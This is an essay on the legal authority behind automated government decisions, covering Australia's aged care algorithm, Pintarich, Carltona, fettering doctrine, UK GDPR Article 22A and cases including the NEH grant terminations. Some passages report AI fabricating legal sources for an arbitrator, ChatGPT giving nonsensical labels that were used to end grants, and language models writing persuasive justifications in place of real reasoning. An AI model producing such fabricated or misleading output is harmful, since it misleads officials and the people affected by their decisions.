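Older Australians who want government-funded help at home first see an assessor, who asks about their health and daily life and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then gives each person a classification, which sets the level of funding, and another determines how urgent the case is. AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, has insisted that the process involves no artificial intelligence. *Aged care single assessment system*, by the national auditor (ANAO), supports this, describing the tool as a "rules-based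 algorithm". Both the tool and the part of the job-seeker system that cancelled payments are rules engines.

This time the government got the legal power first. The Australian Government's *Aged Care Act 2024* deals separately with assessing people's needs, classifying them (section 78) and ranking them by priority (section 86). Section 582 allows the System Governor (the head of the health department) to arrange for computer programs to take steps like these. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) records that senior officials, acting as the System Governor's delegates, have arranged this for both classification and priority decisions. According to the statement, the tool's algorithm classifies people for ongoing home support. The minister made the detailed regulations, the *Aged Care Rules 2025*, less than six weeks before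 the new system began.

Assessors with delegated power still make some other kinds of classification decision, but even experienced assessors don't make them for ongoing home support. An assessor might spend two hours with a woman who has Parkinson's disease and conclude that she needs much more help than the algorithm has given her. If the assessor could enter a higher level, the decision could be correct, but the assessor would have no authority to make it, like the mail room clerk who cancelled the right resident's parking permit.

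According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Guide to Aged Care Law*, the System Governor is responsible for the program's decisions, must take reasonable steps to make sure it acts validly, and can override a decision that "isn't correct". Delegates can also override such decisions. On its face, this power would cover the woman with Parkinson's.

But the guide does not define "correct", and the scope of the override depends on what the word means. If a classification is correct whenever the algorithm has properly applied its own rules to the assessor's answers, the override would cover software faults and little else. A properly calculated classification would count as correct even if it left the woman without enough help. If a classification is correct only when it fits her needs, the power is much wider, and it is hard to explain why so many people were told that their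 results were final.

### What the Ombudsman found, and what nobody has measured

In April 2026, the Ombudsman announced an investigation of automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes the findings, published on 26 October. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the aged care system unreasonably, whereas it had called the job-seeker cancellations contrary to law.

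One reason was that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". The department had also not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. The first said people should be able to seek a review of automated decisions, read a plain explanation and see the rules and algorithms behind them. The second called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce anyone's result.

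The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Evidence about a tool's accuracy can therefore go out of date, as legal authority can.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or work out how often they were wrong. Other evidence is suggestive but weak. More than 1,000 people had asked for a review by the time of AAP's report, but that number is a poor guide to the number of errors, because some people with bad results never ask for a review and some with fair results do. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, gives one family's account of someone with a brain tumour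 who went from level 3 of four under the old scheme to level 3 of eight under the new one, with a fraction of the support.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues more generally that the tool's errors compound, because it combines 11 separate assessment instruments, each with its own error rate. The errors could also partly cancel out, so this is a better reason to be unsure of the results than to think them too low. The article's stronger point is that no studies show how well the assessments predict which services people go on to use or how they fare. The tool's decisions may therefore belong in the cell for decisions made with legal authority but with the wrong answer. The decision about the woman with Parkinson's probably belongs there, but nobody knows how many others do.

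### The case for consistency

The government defends the tool mainly by saying that it treats people alike. Rae said in Parliament that the algorithm relies on assessors' input rather than replacing it, and he stressed "consistency" (The Weekly Source, 2026). The department adds that aged care money is limited and that a standard method shares it out more fairly.

This is a reasonable argument. If assessors could set funding as they saw fit, two women with the same needs might get quite different amounts because one had a generous assessor or a daughter who kept asking for more. A fixed rule protects people who are bad at arguing their case. With a limited budget, extra help for one woman may also mean a longer wait for somebody else.

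It does less to show that the amounts are right, because an algorithm can be consistently wrong. Assessors describe what a person can do, but the algorithm decides how much help that person needs, and its rules may leave out unusual circumstances. Davy, in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, argues that every welfare program has to balance consistency and cost against care for people with complex needs, and that Australian programs have tried to escape this tension by giving part of the decision to a computer. Whoever wrote the scoring rules still had to choose a balance, and that one choice now applies to everyone.

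The Ombudsman recommended changing the law to let assessors with delegated power substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower plan, promised by the government in July 2026, to review results in exceptional circumstances. Clinical delegates would refer complex cases to the department, according to CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the government expects this process to begin in January 2027, and that an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

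Sending cases to the department should keep exceptions more uniform than leaving them to hundreds of assessors, but it will probably be slower. According to the ANAO, about 113,150 people were already waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days.

*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm. The Senate has also passed a bill to restore human control, but the government is blocking it in the lower house, according to *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*.

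### What an authority check would have done

In both systems, an official or assessor answers questions about someone, and software turns the answers into an outcome that the official or assessor cannot change. For job seekers, the law left the outcome to a person's judgement, but in aged care it allows a program to decide.

An authority check on the job-seeker system would have let all 985 cancellations through if someone had copied the Act's conditions into it in 2018 and never updated them. The check would have tested for persistent failures and a rejected excuse, and every case had both. DEWR believed that the amendment changed nothing, so it would have had no reason to update the check.

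The check would have worked if it had been tied to a particular version of section 42AF, so that any amendment stopped cancellations until a lawyer had confirmed the conditions again. The system would then have stopped cancelling payments on 8 April 2022, and somebody would have had to ask the department's lawyers whether it could keep cancelling them as soon as an official rejected an excuse. The lawyers could have answered at the time, since by their own later account they had not designed the amendment for immediate cancellation.

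Stopping the automated cancellations would also have taken little work. The system made fewer than 40 of them a month nationwide, so officials could have considered each one individually. Alternatively, the government could have asked Parliament to change "may" back to "must". That change would have restored the legal basis for every later cancellation, but Joy would still have lost her payment for oversleeping.

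In aged care, the same kind of check would confirm that an arrangement existed under section 582, that the assessment was complete and that the arrangement covered this type of decision. The result would pass, and the woman with Parkinson's would still have too little help. Finding the error in her case requires testing whether people's funding meets their needs, and only someone with the power to change the result can correct it. Until Parliament gives assessors that power, a properly built authority check would block an assessor who tried to correct the error.

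## Who holds the power when a machine decides or advises

The aged care Act allows a program to classify people and makes the head of the health department responsible for the result. Most statutes have no such arrangement. Gordon (2026), a judge of Australia's High Court, suggested in *National Administrative Law Conference 2026 Opening Remarks* that anyone using AI in public decisions should ask what the task is, who performs it and who is legally responsible for the result. The answers depend on whether a machine makes the decision, somebody has tried to delegate a power to it, or it advises a person who then signs the decision.

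### The letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, spoke to both men and agreed to give Pintarich until the end of January to pay the tax itself. According to Celantano's notes, the office would consider the interest separately.

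To confirm this, Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, described as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano did not read the letter. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2015 the office refused to waive the interest, and later told him it had sent the letter in error. A year after the refusal, it waived a small part of the interest.

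Pintarich argued that the office had already waived the interest in December 2014 and could not decide again. He lost two to one in the Federal Court of Australia, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that the lump sum would settle everything. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. Celantano had not reached any conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he needed a senior officer's approval to waive so much.

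The office had the power, the officer handling the file could use it, and a letter went out in the proper form, but the letter was not based on a decision.

Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the expectation of a human mind behind every decision may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would take it for a decision. A letter from an authorised tax officer passes that test, though a tax demand from a dog catcher would not. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets the wrong text back and signs it without checking. He thought nobody could safely rely on such letters if agencies could disown them.

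The majority answered that the case was unusual and unlikely to recur often. That may have been a fair forecast for template letters in 2018, but an office that lets a language model draft its correspondence will probably send many more letters that no official has read closely.

The disagreement affects people differently depending on whether the machine's mistake favors or harms them. Suppose a program drafts letters for a council's permits manager, who has the power to waive fines and cancel permits. She sends two letters without reading them. One mistakenly tells a man that the council has waived his parking fines, and the other mistakenly tells a woman that it has cancelled her permit.

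| | On the majority's view | On Kerr's view |
|---|---|---|
| **Letter waiving the fines** | There is no waiver, and he still owes the money. | There is a waiver, unless the council shows that it was invalid. |
| **Letter cancelling the permit** | There is no cancellation, and she still has a permit. | There is a cancellation, which she can ask a court to set aside. |

The majority's view seems better for the woman, but she may struggle to enforce it because some routes to court are open only to people challenging a "decision". Huggins (2021) warns in *Addressing Disconnection* that fully automated discretionary decisions might escape review under Australia's main federal statute on judicial review. Agencies would then have what other scholars call a "perverse incentive" to remove people from the process altogether.

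This worry may be overstated. The majority found little help in the cases on reviewable decisions, and accepted that its general account of a decision might not suit every issue. The same statute also lets people challenge an agency's failure to make a decision it had a duty to make. But the judgment did not deal with automation, as Huggins rightly says, and the High Court refused to hear an appeal.

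Kerr also pointed out that the tax office could have accepted that the letter was a decision but argued that the decision was invalid, because Celantano had never considered the statutory grounds for waiving interest. The office chose not to make this argument, which might have succeeded even on Kerr's approach, since an invalid decision can sometimes be ignored and made again.

### Deeming a program's decision to be an official's

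Parliament can avoid much of this argument with a deeming provision. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found 35 Australian federal Acts that allow computers to make decisions. The usual clause covers programs that an official has arranged to use and still controls.

Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act is typical. It lets the Secretary use computer programs "for any purposes for which the Secretary may make decisions", without distinguishing arithmetic from judgement. Parliament added it through a 2001 debt recovery bill, which the government said would allow debts to be deducted automatically from people's payments. Jobberns and Guihot found that most such clauses passed with little or no debate.

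Section 495A of Australia's *Migration Act 1958* covers powers and obligations as well as decisions, but only those under listed parts of the Act. The Minister can add to the list by legislative instrument. Migration Alliance (2014), a body for migration agents, concluded that every decision a program made in the online visa system counted as the Minister's personal decision.

These clauses settle who made a decision, but not every question that arises when the program makes an error. The Secretary can make only the decisions that the Act allows, so a formula that would be unlawful if the Secretary applied it by hand is also unlawful when a program applies it. Section 6A was in force throughout Robodebt but provided no legal basis for averaging.

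Section 6A is harder to apply to powers that depend on an official being satisfied of something, because it does not deem the Secretary to be satisfied when a program decides. Perhaps treating the program's decision as the Secretary's implies that the Secretary was satisfied, since otherwise the provision would be useless for a large share of the Secretary's work. On a stricter reading, programs may make only decisions that need no such judgement. Huggins cites Justice Perry's suggestion that using fixed rules for a discretionary decision, with no human oversight, could amount to a failure to exercise the discretion.

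The power to correct a program's mistakes may also be narrow. Section 495B of the Migration Act lets the Minister replace a program's decision with one more favourable to the applicant, but only where a certificate states that the program was not functioning correctly. A program that applies a mistaken rule as written is functioning correctly, at least in the ordinary sense. It is similarly unclear whether the power to override an aged care classification that "isn't correct" covers one produced by correctly applying a mistaken rule.

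The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's guidance, updated in March 2026, is stricter than the older clauses. A system that makes a decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The provision must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, as having ultimate responsibility. This is usually the minister or the head of the agency, but the guidance also allows a body with its own legal personality to be nominated instead.

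If a system would exercise discretion or judgement, the agency should take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a draft. Senate committees will look for programs that might fetter a discretion. Under the guidance, agencies should also work out what happens after an official replaces a program's decision, including whether the person affected can seek merits review of the replacement.

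This should produce better clauses in future, but the guidance is advice to agencies preparing bills and does not amend the 35 existing Acts. Nominating a departmental secretary makes somebody answerable for a decision, but the secretary may not understand how the program reached it.

### Whether software can receive a power

Without a deeming provision, an agency might argue that the ordinary rules on acting for someone else already cover software. These rules include delegation and the Carltona principle, which British ministers rely on heavily. Under the Carltona principle, a department's officials can use the minister's power without formal delegation.

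The principle takes its name from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The government had requisitioned a food company's factory during the war, and the company objected that an official had made the decision. The Court of Appeal replied that ministers could not personally attend to everything Parliament asks of them. An official's decision therefore counts as the minister's, and the minister answers for it to Parliament.

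In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, warned public bodies not to assume that either rule extends to automated systems. There is a reasonable argument that both should. *Carltona* rested on the volume of work and the minister's answerability, and both reasons apply to software. A minister can answer for a program about as easily as for a junior official they have never met.

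Officials have also always used tools. A clerk who looks up a surcharge in a printed table has not delegated anything to the table, and using a program to calculate the same surcharge is not obviously different. *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, an article from the Toronto law firm Torkin Manes, explains that in Canadian law the presumption against passing on a delegated power covers discretionary and adjudicative decisions but not purely administrative tasks. Where a statute lets an official delegate a discretion, courts expect criteria to guide whoever receives it. A program may follow such criteria more strictly than a person would.

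The argument is much weaker when the decision involves a choice. An official acting for a minister can ask a question or notice that a rule makes no sense for the person in front of her, and her superiors can discipline her if she acts badly. The New South Wales Ombudsman also points out that only a legal person can hold a statutory power, which counts against treating software as a delegate. Sales adds that legislators often did not have automated systems in mind when they decided who should hold a power.

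Later legislation is further evidence. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament would hardly have needed this provision if *Carltona* already covered computers. The inference isn't conclusive, because parliaments sometimes legislate just to remove doubt, but together with Australia's 35 Acts it suggests that legislators don't expect power to pass to software automatically.

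It is also unsettled how much human thought the law requires. *Struggling to Combat the Code* (Sinclair, 2025) lists several questions that automation has raised, including whether administrative decisions need human cognition. Sales thinks the problem may be minor while a person actively decides with AI as an aid. It becomes serious when nobody takes part in individual cases, and courts will then have to decide whether the system's output is a "decision" under the statute.

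In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court dealt with a similar problem in private arbitration. An arbitrator had rejected a care provider's claim for about $1.2 million, and his reasons relied on legal sources that did not exist, apparently invented by an AI tool. The court annulled the award, holding that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power", as Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026) report in *When AI Hallucinates the Law*.

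Torkin Manes reads the ruling broadly, as allowing officials and judges to use AI for research and clerical work but not for decisions or the reasons for them. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* is more cautious and stresses that using AI was not in itself the ground for annulment. The cautious reading seems safer because the court relied partly on the parties' freedom to choose their own arbitrator, and people claiming benefits don't choose the official who handles their claim.

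The case also shows how easily errors distract from the question of who holds authority. If the tool had supplied only genuine sources, the arbitrator would have given away just as much of his power, but probably nobody would have noticed.

### When an official signs what a machine recommends

Many public bodies avoid these questions by having a person sign every decision. If the law gives that person the power, the signature shows that the right person issued the decision, but not that they used the power themselves. Judges developed tests for this long before computers, in cases about officials who relied too heavily on a policy or on someone else's opinion.

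The leading British case on fettering is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). A government department gave grants for industrial equipment but refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because a department that handles many applications may adopt a rule, as long as it is still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

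An official can lawfully follow a program's recommendation most of the time, but she fetters her discretion if she follows it every time as a matter of office routine. Sales observes that people will sometimes present relevant facts that the algorithm was not built to handle, and that the official must not refuse to consider them. He also accepts that courts increasingly value consistent policies, which automated systems can help apply.

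A related rule forbids acting under dictation, which means letting someone without the power make the decision. In *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister's policy was to allow such digging only if the agriculture minister did not object. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused permission. A judge quashed the refusal because the housing minister, though free to take his colleague's advice, had let him decide.

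A similar policy for software might be "cancel the permit if the model scores the holder above 90". The manager signs each letter, but the score determines the outcome. Sales suggests that relying on a system could be lawful if the official can show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. The aged care assessors would fail the second requirement, which is why the government needed a statute giving the program the power to decide.

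Rules engines and language models pose somewhat different risks. A rules engine can ignore an unusual fact because it has no field for it, which is close to the classic case of fettering. A language model can read the whole file and respond to the unusual fact, but it can also write a persuasive case for its answer. A written explanation is therefore no longer the fairly good evidence it once was that somebody had thought about a case. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an essay on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, raises concerns about giving overworked officials this kind of help, and asks whether AI should make justifications so easy for the Nevada referees who decide appeals over unemployment benefits.

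A machine can also take a decision away from an official by controlling what reaches her. In *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023), the High Court of Australia considered the Minister's exclusive power to replace a tribunal's visa decision with a more favourable one in the "public interest". Officials screened requests to use the power under the Minister's instructions and passed on those they thought unique or exceptional. The judges held that the officials had exceeded their authority, because by rejecting requests they were in effect judging the public interest themselves.

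Courts don't have to treat software more generously than they treat those officials. A program that sorts files by urgency probably leaves the decision with whoever the statute gave it to. But if it closes files that nobody will ever open, it has in effect refused them.

### The duty to find out whether the tool works

An official who considers the whole file carefully can still act unlawfully if she has no idea whether the recommendation is sound. The British authority on this is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1976). A newly elected council dropped a plan to replace its selective grammar schools, and so had little time to choose pupils for those schools. The Secretary of State thought this unreasonable, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

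The Secretary of State lost. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker has to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies this duty to AI. He argues that when a system materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The amount of checking should depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

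Courts intervene only if no reasonable public body could have thought it had enough information to decide, not merely because further checks would have been sensible. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because the more an official depends on a recommendation, the more irrational it becomes to know nothing about where it came from.

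The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who is barred from working with children or vulnerable adults in parts of the UK, would be a good test. In *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, Illingworth (2026) reports that its caseworkers now receive an AI-written summary with every barring referral, about 1,200 a month. The service has not published a figure for the summaries' accuracy. It may have tested them privately, and caseworkers can still read the evidence. But a caseworker who relies on a summary that omits something important is in much the same position as the Northern Territory minister whose briefing papers left out the relevant section of the Water Act.

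In Huq's view, accuracy matters to legality even when an official clearly has the authority to act. An official with the power to bar someone may be using that power unlawfully if they rely on a tool that nobody has checked.

### When a score counts as the decision

Human involvement also matters in data protection law, but for a different purpose. The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, used to prohibit significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless the person consented, a contract required the decision or the law authorised it. Articles 22A to 22D replaced that general prohibition on 5 February 2026.

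Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22B still restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation may make such a decision with the person's explicit consent. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest in the processing.

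For other personal data, organisations can generally automate significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. According to Huq, these safeguards let people receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

None of these articles gives a public body legal power to decide anything. Data protection law may no longer prevent a council from using a program to cancel parking permits, but the Act on parking permits still might. The new articles could mislead an official who reads only them.

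Huq points out a gap in the Article 22C safeguards. They do not apply if an official is meaningfully involved, even where AI materially influenced the outcome. Whether a person is protected therefore depends heavily on which stage counts as the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, describes profiling as strictly the stage before a decision. On that view, a score is only an input, however closely people follow it.

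The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman would have had rights only against the bank, which did not know how the agency calculated the score.

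UK courts can consider this ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU. Article 22A's reference to profiling supports the same conclusion, but less strongly.

The ruling concerned a private loan, so nobody needed a statutory power to refuse it. Its reasoning is more awkward to apply to a public body. Suppose a contractor scores permit holders and the manager cancels the permit of everyone with a high score. If the contractor's score is the real decision, someone without the power to cancel permits has made it. The Victorian Ombudsman reasoned similarly about Tenix when council officers approved its recommendations on parking fines almost as fast as they arrived. But a court applying data protection law would ask what the contractor owes the permit holder, such as an explanation, whereas a court reviewing the cancellation would ask whether the manager had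 decided anything, and could set the cancellation aside.

### How far officials defer to machines

Dictation, meaningful involvement and the SCHUFA test all depend partly on how officials behave when a machine advises them. Psychologists call excessive reliance on such advice "automation bias". *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) traces the idea to aircraft cockpits and quotes a 1996 definition, in which people use automated cues instead of "vigilant information seeking and processing".

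Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions about renewing teachers' contracts, using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit investigations had just made them wary.

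These results show that people defer to algorithms no more than they defer to experts. They do not show that officials think independently, because people may defer to experts too much. The council officers who approved Tenix's recommendations so quickly, for example, were deferring to a human contractor.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 real arrests in which a judge had to decide whether to require cash bail. The judge received an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases and decided the others without them. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate, and an earlier analysis of the trial had found little overall effect on what the judge decided. The judge clearly did not just approve whatever the algorithm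 recommended, but one county's judge is weak evidence about caseworkers with hundreds of files.

For a time, a technical fault caused the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families for risk to children, to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff used other information they had about the families and were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

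This suggests that officials can exercise real judgement over a machine's advice if they have their own information about the case and some way to disagree. It is hard to tell from a particular office's records whether they do so. An official who accepts 99 per cent of recommendations may be signing without reading, or she may be checking carefully and using a very good tool. An agency could find out by occasionally adding a wrong recommendation to her queue and seeing whether she catches it before it reaches anyone.

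## Court cases in other countries, sorted by what failed

An agency can plant errors to test an official, but the people affected by her decisions can't. If they think a system is faulty, they usually have to sue on a ground that a court will accept. They can challenge the agency's power to use the system, the procedure it followed, or the accuracy of the results. In six cases from the United States, Britain and South Africa, claimants often raised several of these grounds at once, so it matters which one the judges relied on.

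### Who ended the humanities grants

The clearest ruling on legal power concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency that funds scholarship. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grantees received letters ending grants worth a combined total of over $100 million. McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, described how this happened in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

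The agency's staff had first rated its grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the President had told agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then took over. Both worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the President's executive office. Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the staff had not connected with DEI and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI". He did not define the term, and neither man read the grant applications.

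ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied cities over their building codes, and for a plan to digitise old medical books with folding flaps, which it said would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Nobody told the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT had written these explanations. When lawyers later showed him some of the explanations, he agreed that they made no sense.

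McMahon could decide who had the power to end the grants without counting the bad labels. Congress gave the agency's chairperson the power to award grants, normally only after receiving advice from an expert council. The few provisions about grants already awarded also put the chairperson in charge. No statute gave DOGE any role, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE was purely advisory. The President's executive orders could not give DOGE that power, because an order cannot create a power that Congress has withheld or given to someone else.

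The government replied that McDonald had made the decision. His name was on the letters, and he testified that he was "the final decider". But Fox had prepared the list and sent the letters, and DOGE staff had typed McDonald's signature. On 1 April McDonald had asked Fox to spare some of the grants, but told him "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters a "fig leaf". McDonald's position was worse than that of the British housing minister who let the agriculture minister decide about a gravel pit, because the housing minister had at least chosen the policy himself.

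ChatGPT hardly matters on this ground, because Fox would have had no power to end the grants even if he had read every application and sorted them perfectly. The objection to DOGE would not have applied if McDonald had used ChatGPT himself and then decided for himself. He might still have lost, because McMahon found nothing in the statute that authorised anyone to revoke grants wholesale for a new administration's ideological reasons.

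McMahon also held that the terminations were unconstitutional because they discriminated by viewpoint and by characteristics such as race, religion and sex. ChatGPT had flagged a series of talks about Chinese American veterans but not a program for veterans in West Texas. She wrote that the government could not blame the software, because AI classifications that the government adopts in official action count as its own. A more accurate model would not have helped much, because although it would not have flagged the book on plastics, it would have identified the grants about Black or Jewish history more reliably.

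When McMahon certified the case as a class action, she wrote that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because any grant with the label was marked for termination. She declared that the terminations had no legal effect and barred the government from enforcing them, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately.

American courts strictly limit claims of this kind when no statute provides for them. McMahon therefore distinguished a body that misapplies a power Congress gave it from a body that Congress gave no power at all. This is fairly close to the distinction Justice Scalia called a mirage in *City of Arlington*, which McMahon cites in the same passage. In the United States, the distinction apparently still helps decide when a court may step in.

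### A formula without a rule

The Arkansas Department of Human Services pays for help at home with tasks such as bathing and dressing. Its nurses used to have discretion over how many hours each person received. In 2016 the department replaced that discretion with an algorithm, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Low-income people with severe physical disabilities sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in the claimants' favour.

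In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled against the department because it had adopted the rule without giving the public adequate notice, which state law requires. His ruling was not based on the depth of the cuts. He barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule.

The department had lost because it failed to give public notice. It then proposed an emergency rule, which requires no notice, and regained its authority when a committee of legislators approved the rule the same week. Griffen held the department in contempt of court, but the state's Supreme Court disagreed by five to two in April 2019. The court reasoned that the department had been told to adopt a rule and "did just that", as quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

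The department said that Griffen's rulings, combined with federal guidance, had left it unable to enrol anyone or to carry out regular assessments for the 8,800 people already in the program. It soon had 870 unprocessed applications. But the algorithm also had a serious error, which an emergency rule could not correct. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, which mostly reduced people's hours.

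*Ledgerwood* fits better under power than under procedure, even though the department's mistake was to skip a step, because the department could not lawfully use the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it adopted a valid rule. This was true even when the algorithm gave the right answer.

### Face recognition with too few limits

South Wales Police used cameras to scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. The software could scan up to 50 faces a second. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces at about 50 events in 2017 and 2018, nearly all belonging to people the police did not suspect of anything. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras once while shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest.

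In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled mostly in favour of Edward Bridges, who had challenged the force's use of live facial recognition cameras. The lower court had found that the police's common law powers were enough to let them use the cameras. But European human rights law also requires any interference with private life to be "in accordance with the law", meaning that clear rules must limit what officials can do. The Court of Appeal held that the force's policies left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

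This is almost the reverse of fettering, since these officers had hardly any rules to follow. The case is hard to sort because the police had a power, but it lacked the limits that would have made its use lawful. One could call this a failure of authority, because a court cannot check whether an officer has stayed within limits that nobody has set. One could also reasonably say that the police had authority all along and only lacked a decent policy. The force later resumed using face recognition under revised policies, which slightly favours the second view.

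The court also found two failures of procedure. The force's assessment of the effects on data protection was deficient. The force had also breached its duty to consider equality, because it had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data. The judges accepted that a company might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but thought this did not excuse the police from their duty.

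The court faulted the police for not checking whether the software was biased, but did not find that it was. Bridges therefore won on a point about accuracy without having to show that the software was inaccurate. The judges also agreed with the lower court that the two uses of the cameras near him had been proportionate, so better results on those days would not have changed the outcome.

### Wrong answers as a breach of due process

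In Idaho, the formula itself was at fault. The state used it to set individual care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid, a public health program. In 2011 many budgets fell sharply. When families asked why, the state refused to explain the formula, calling it a trade secret. The families sued in *K.W. v Armstrong*, and the court made the state disclose it.

The formula rested on poor data. The state had built it from records of past spending, after discarding about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps. In 2016 the federal judge, Lynn Winmill, held that the formula produced arbitrary results and so deprived people of their benefits without due process, the US Constitution's guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes someone's property. People could appeal their budgets, but they had no clear standards to argue from, and many would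 have needed help to appeal. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a new method.

Winmill accepted that the state could use a formula to set budgets, but he objected that this one was too unreliable for the purpose. He had to express that as a breach of due process because a federal court could not simply recalculate 4,000 budgets. A formula can get some people's budgets wrong without being arbitrary, and there is no agreed error rate at which inaccuracy becomes a constitutional violation.

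Michigan's system had a much worse record, but the courts never based a decision on its accuracy. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to detect fraud. It compared people's claims with their employers' records and sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with Deanna Amato's annual pay. It then sent an online questionnaire. If someone did not reply within ten days, perhaps because she had stopped using the account when she found a job, the program could find that she had committed fraud. The agency charged penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits and seized tax refunds and wages to collect them.

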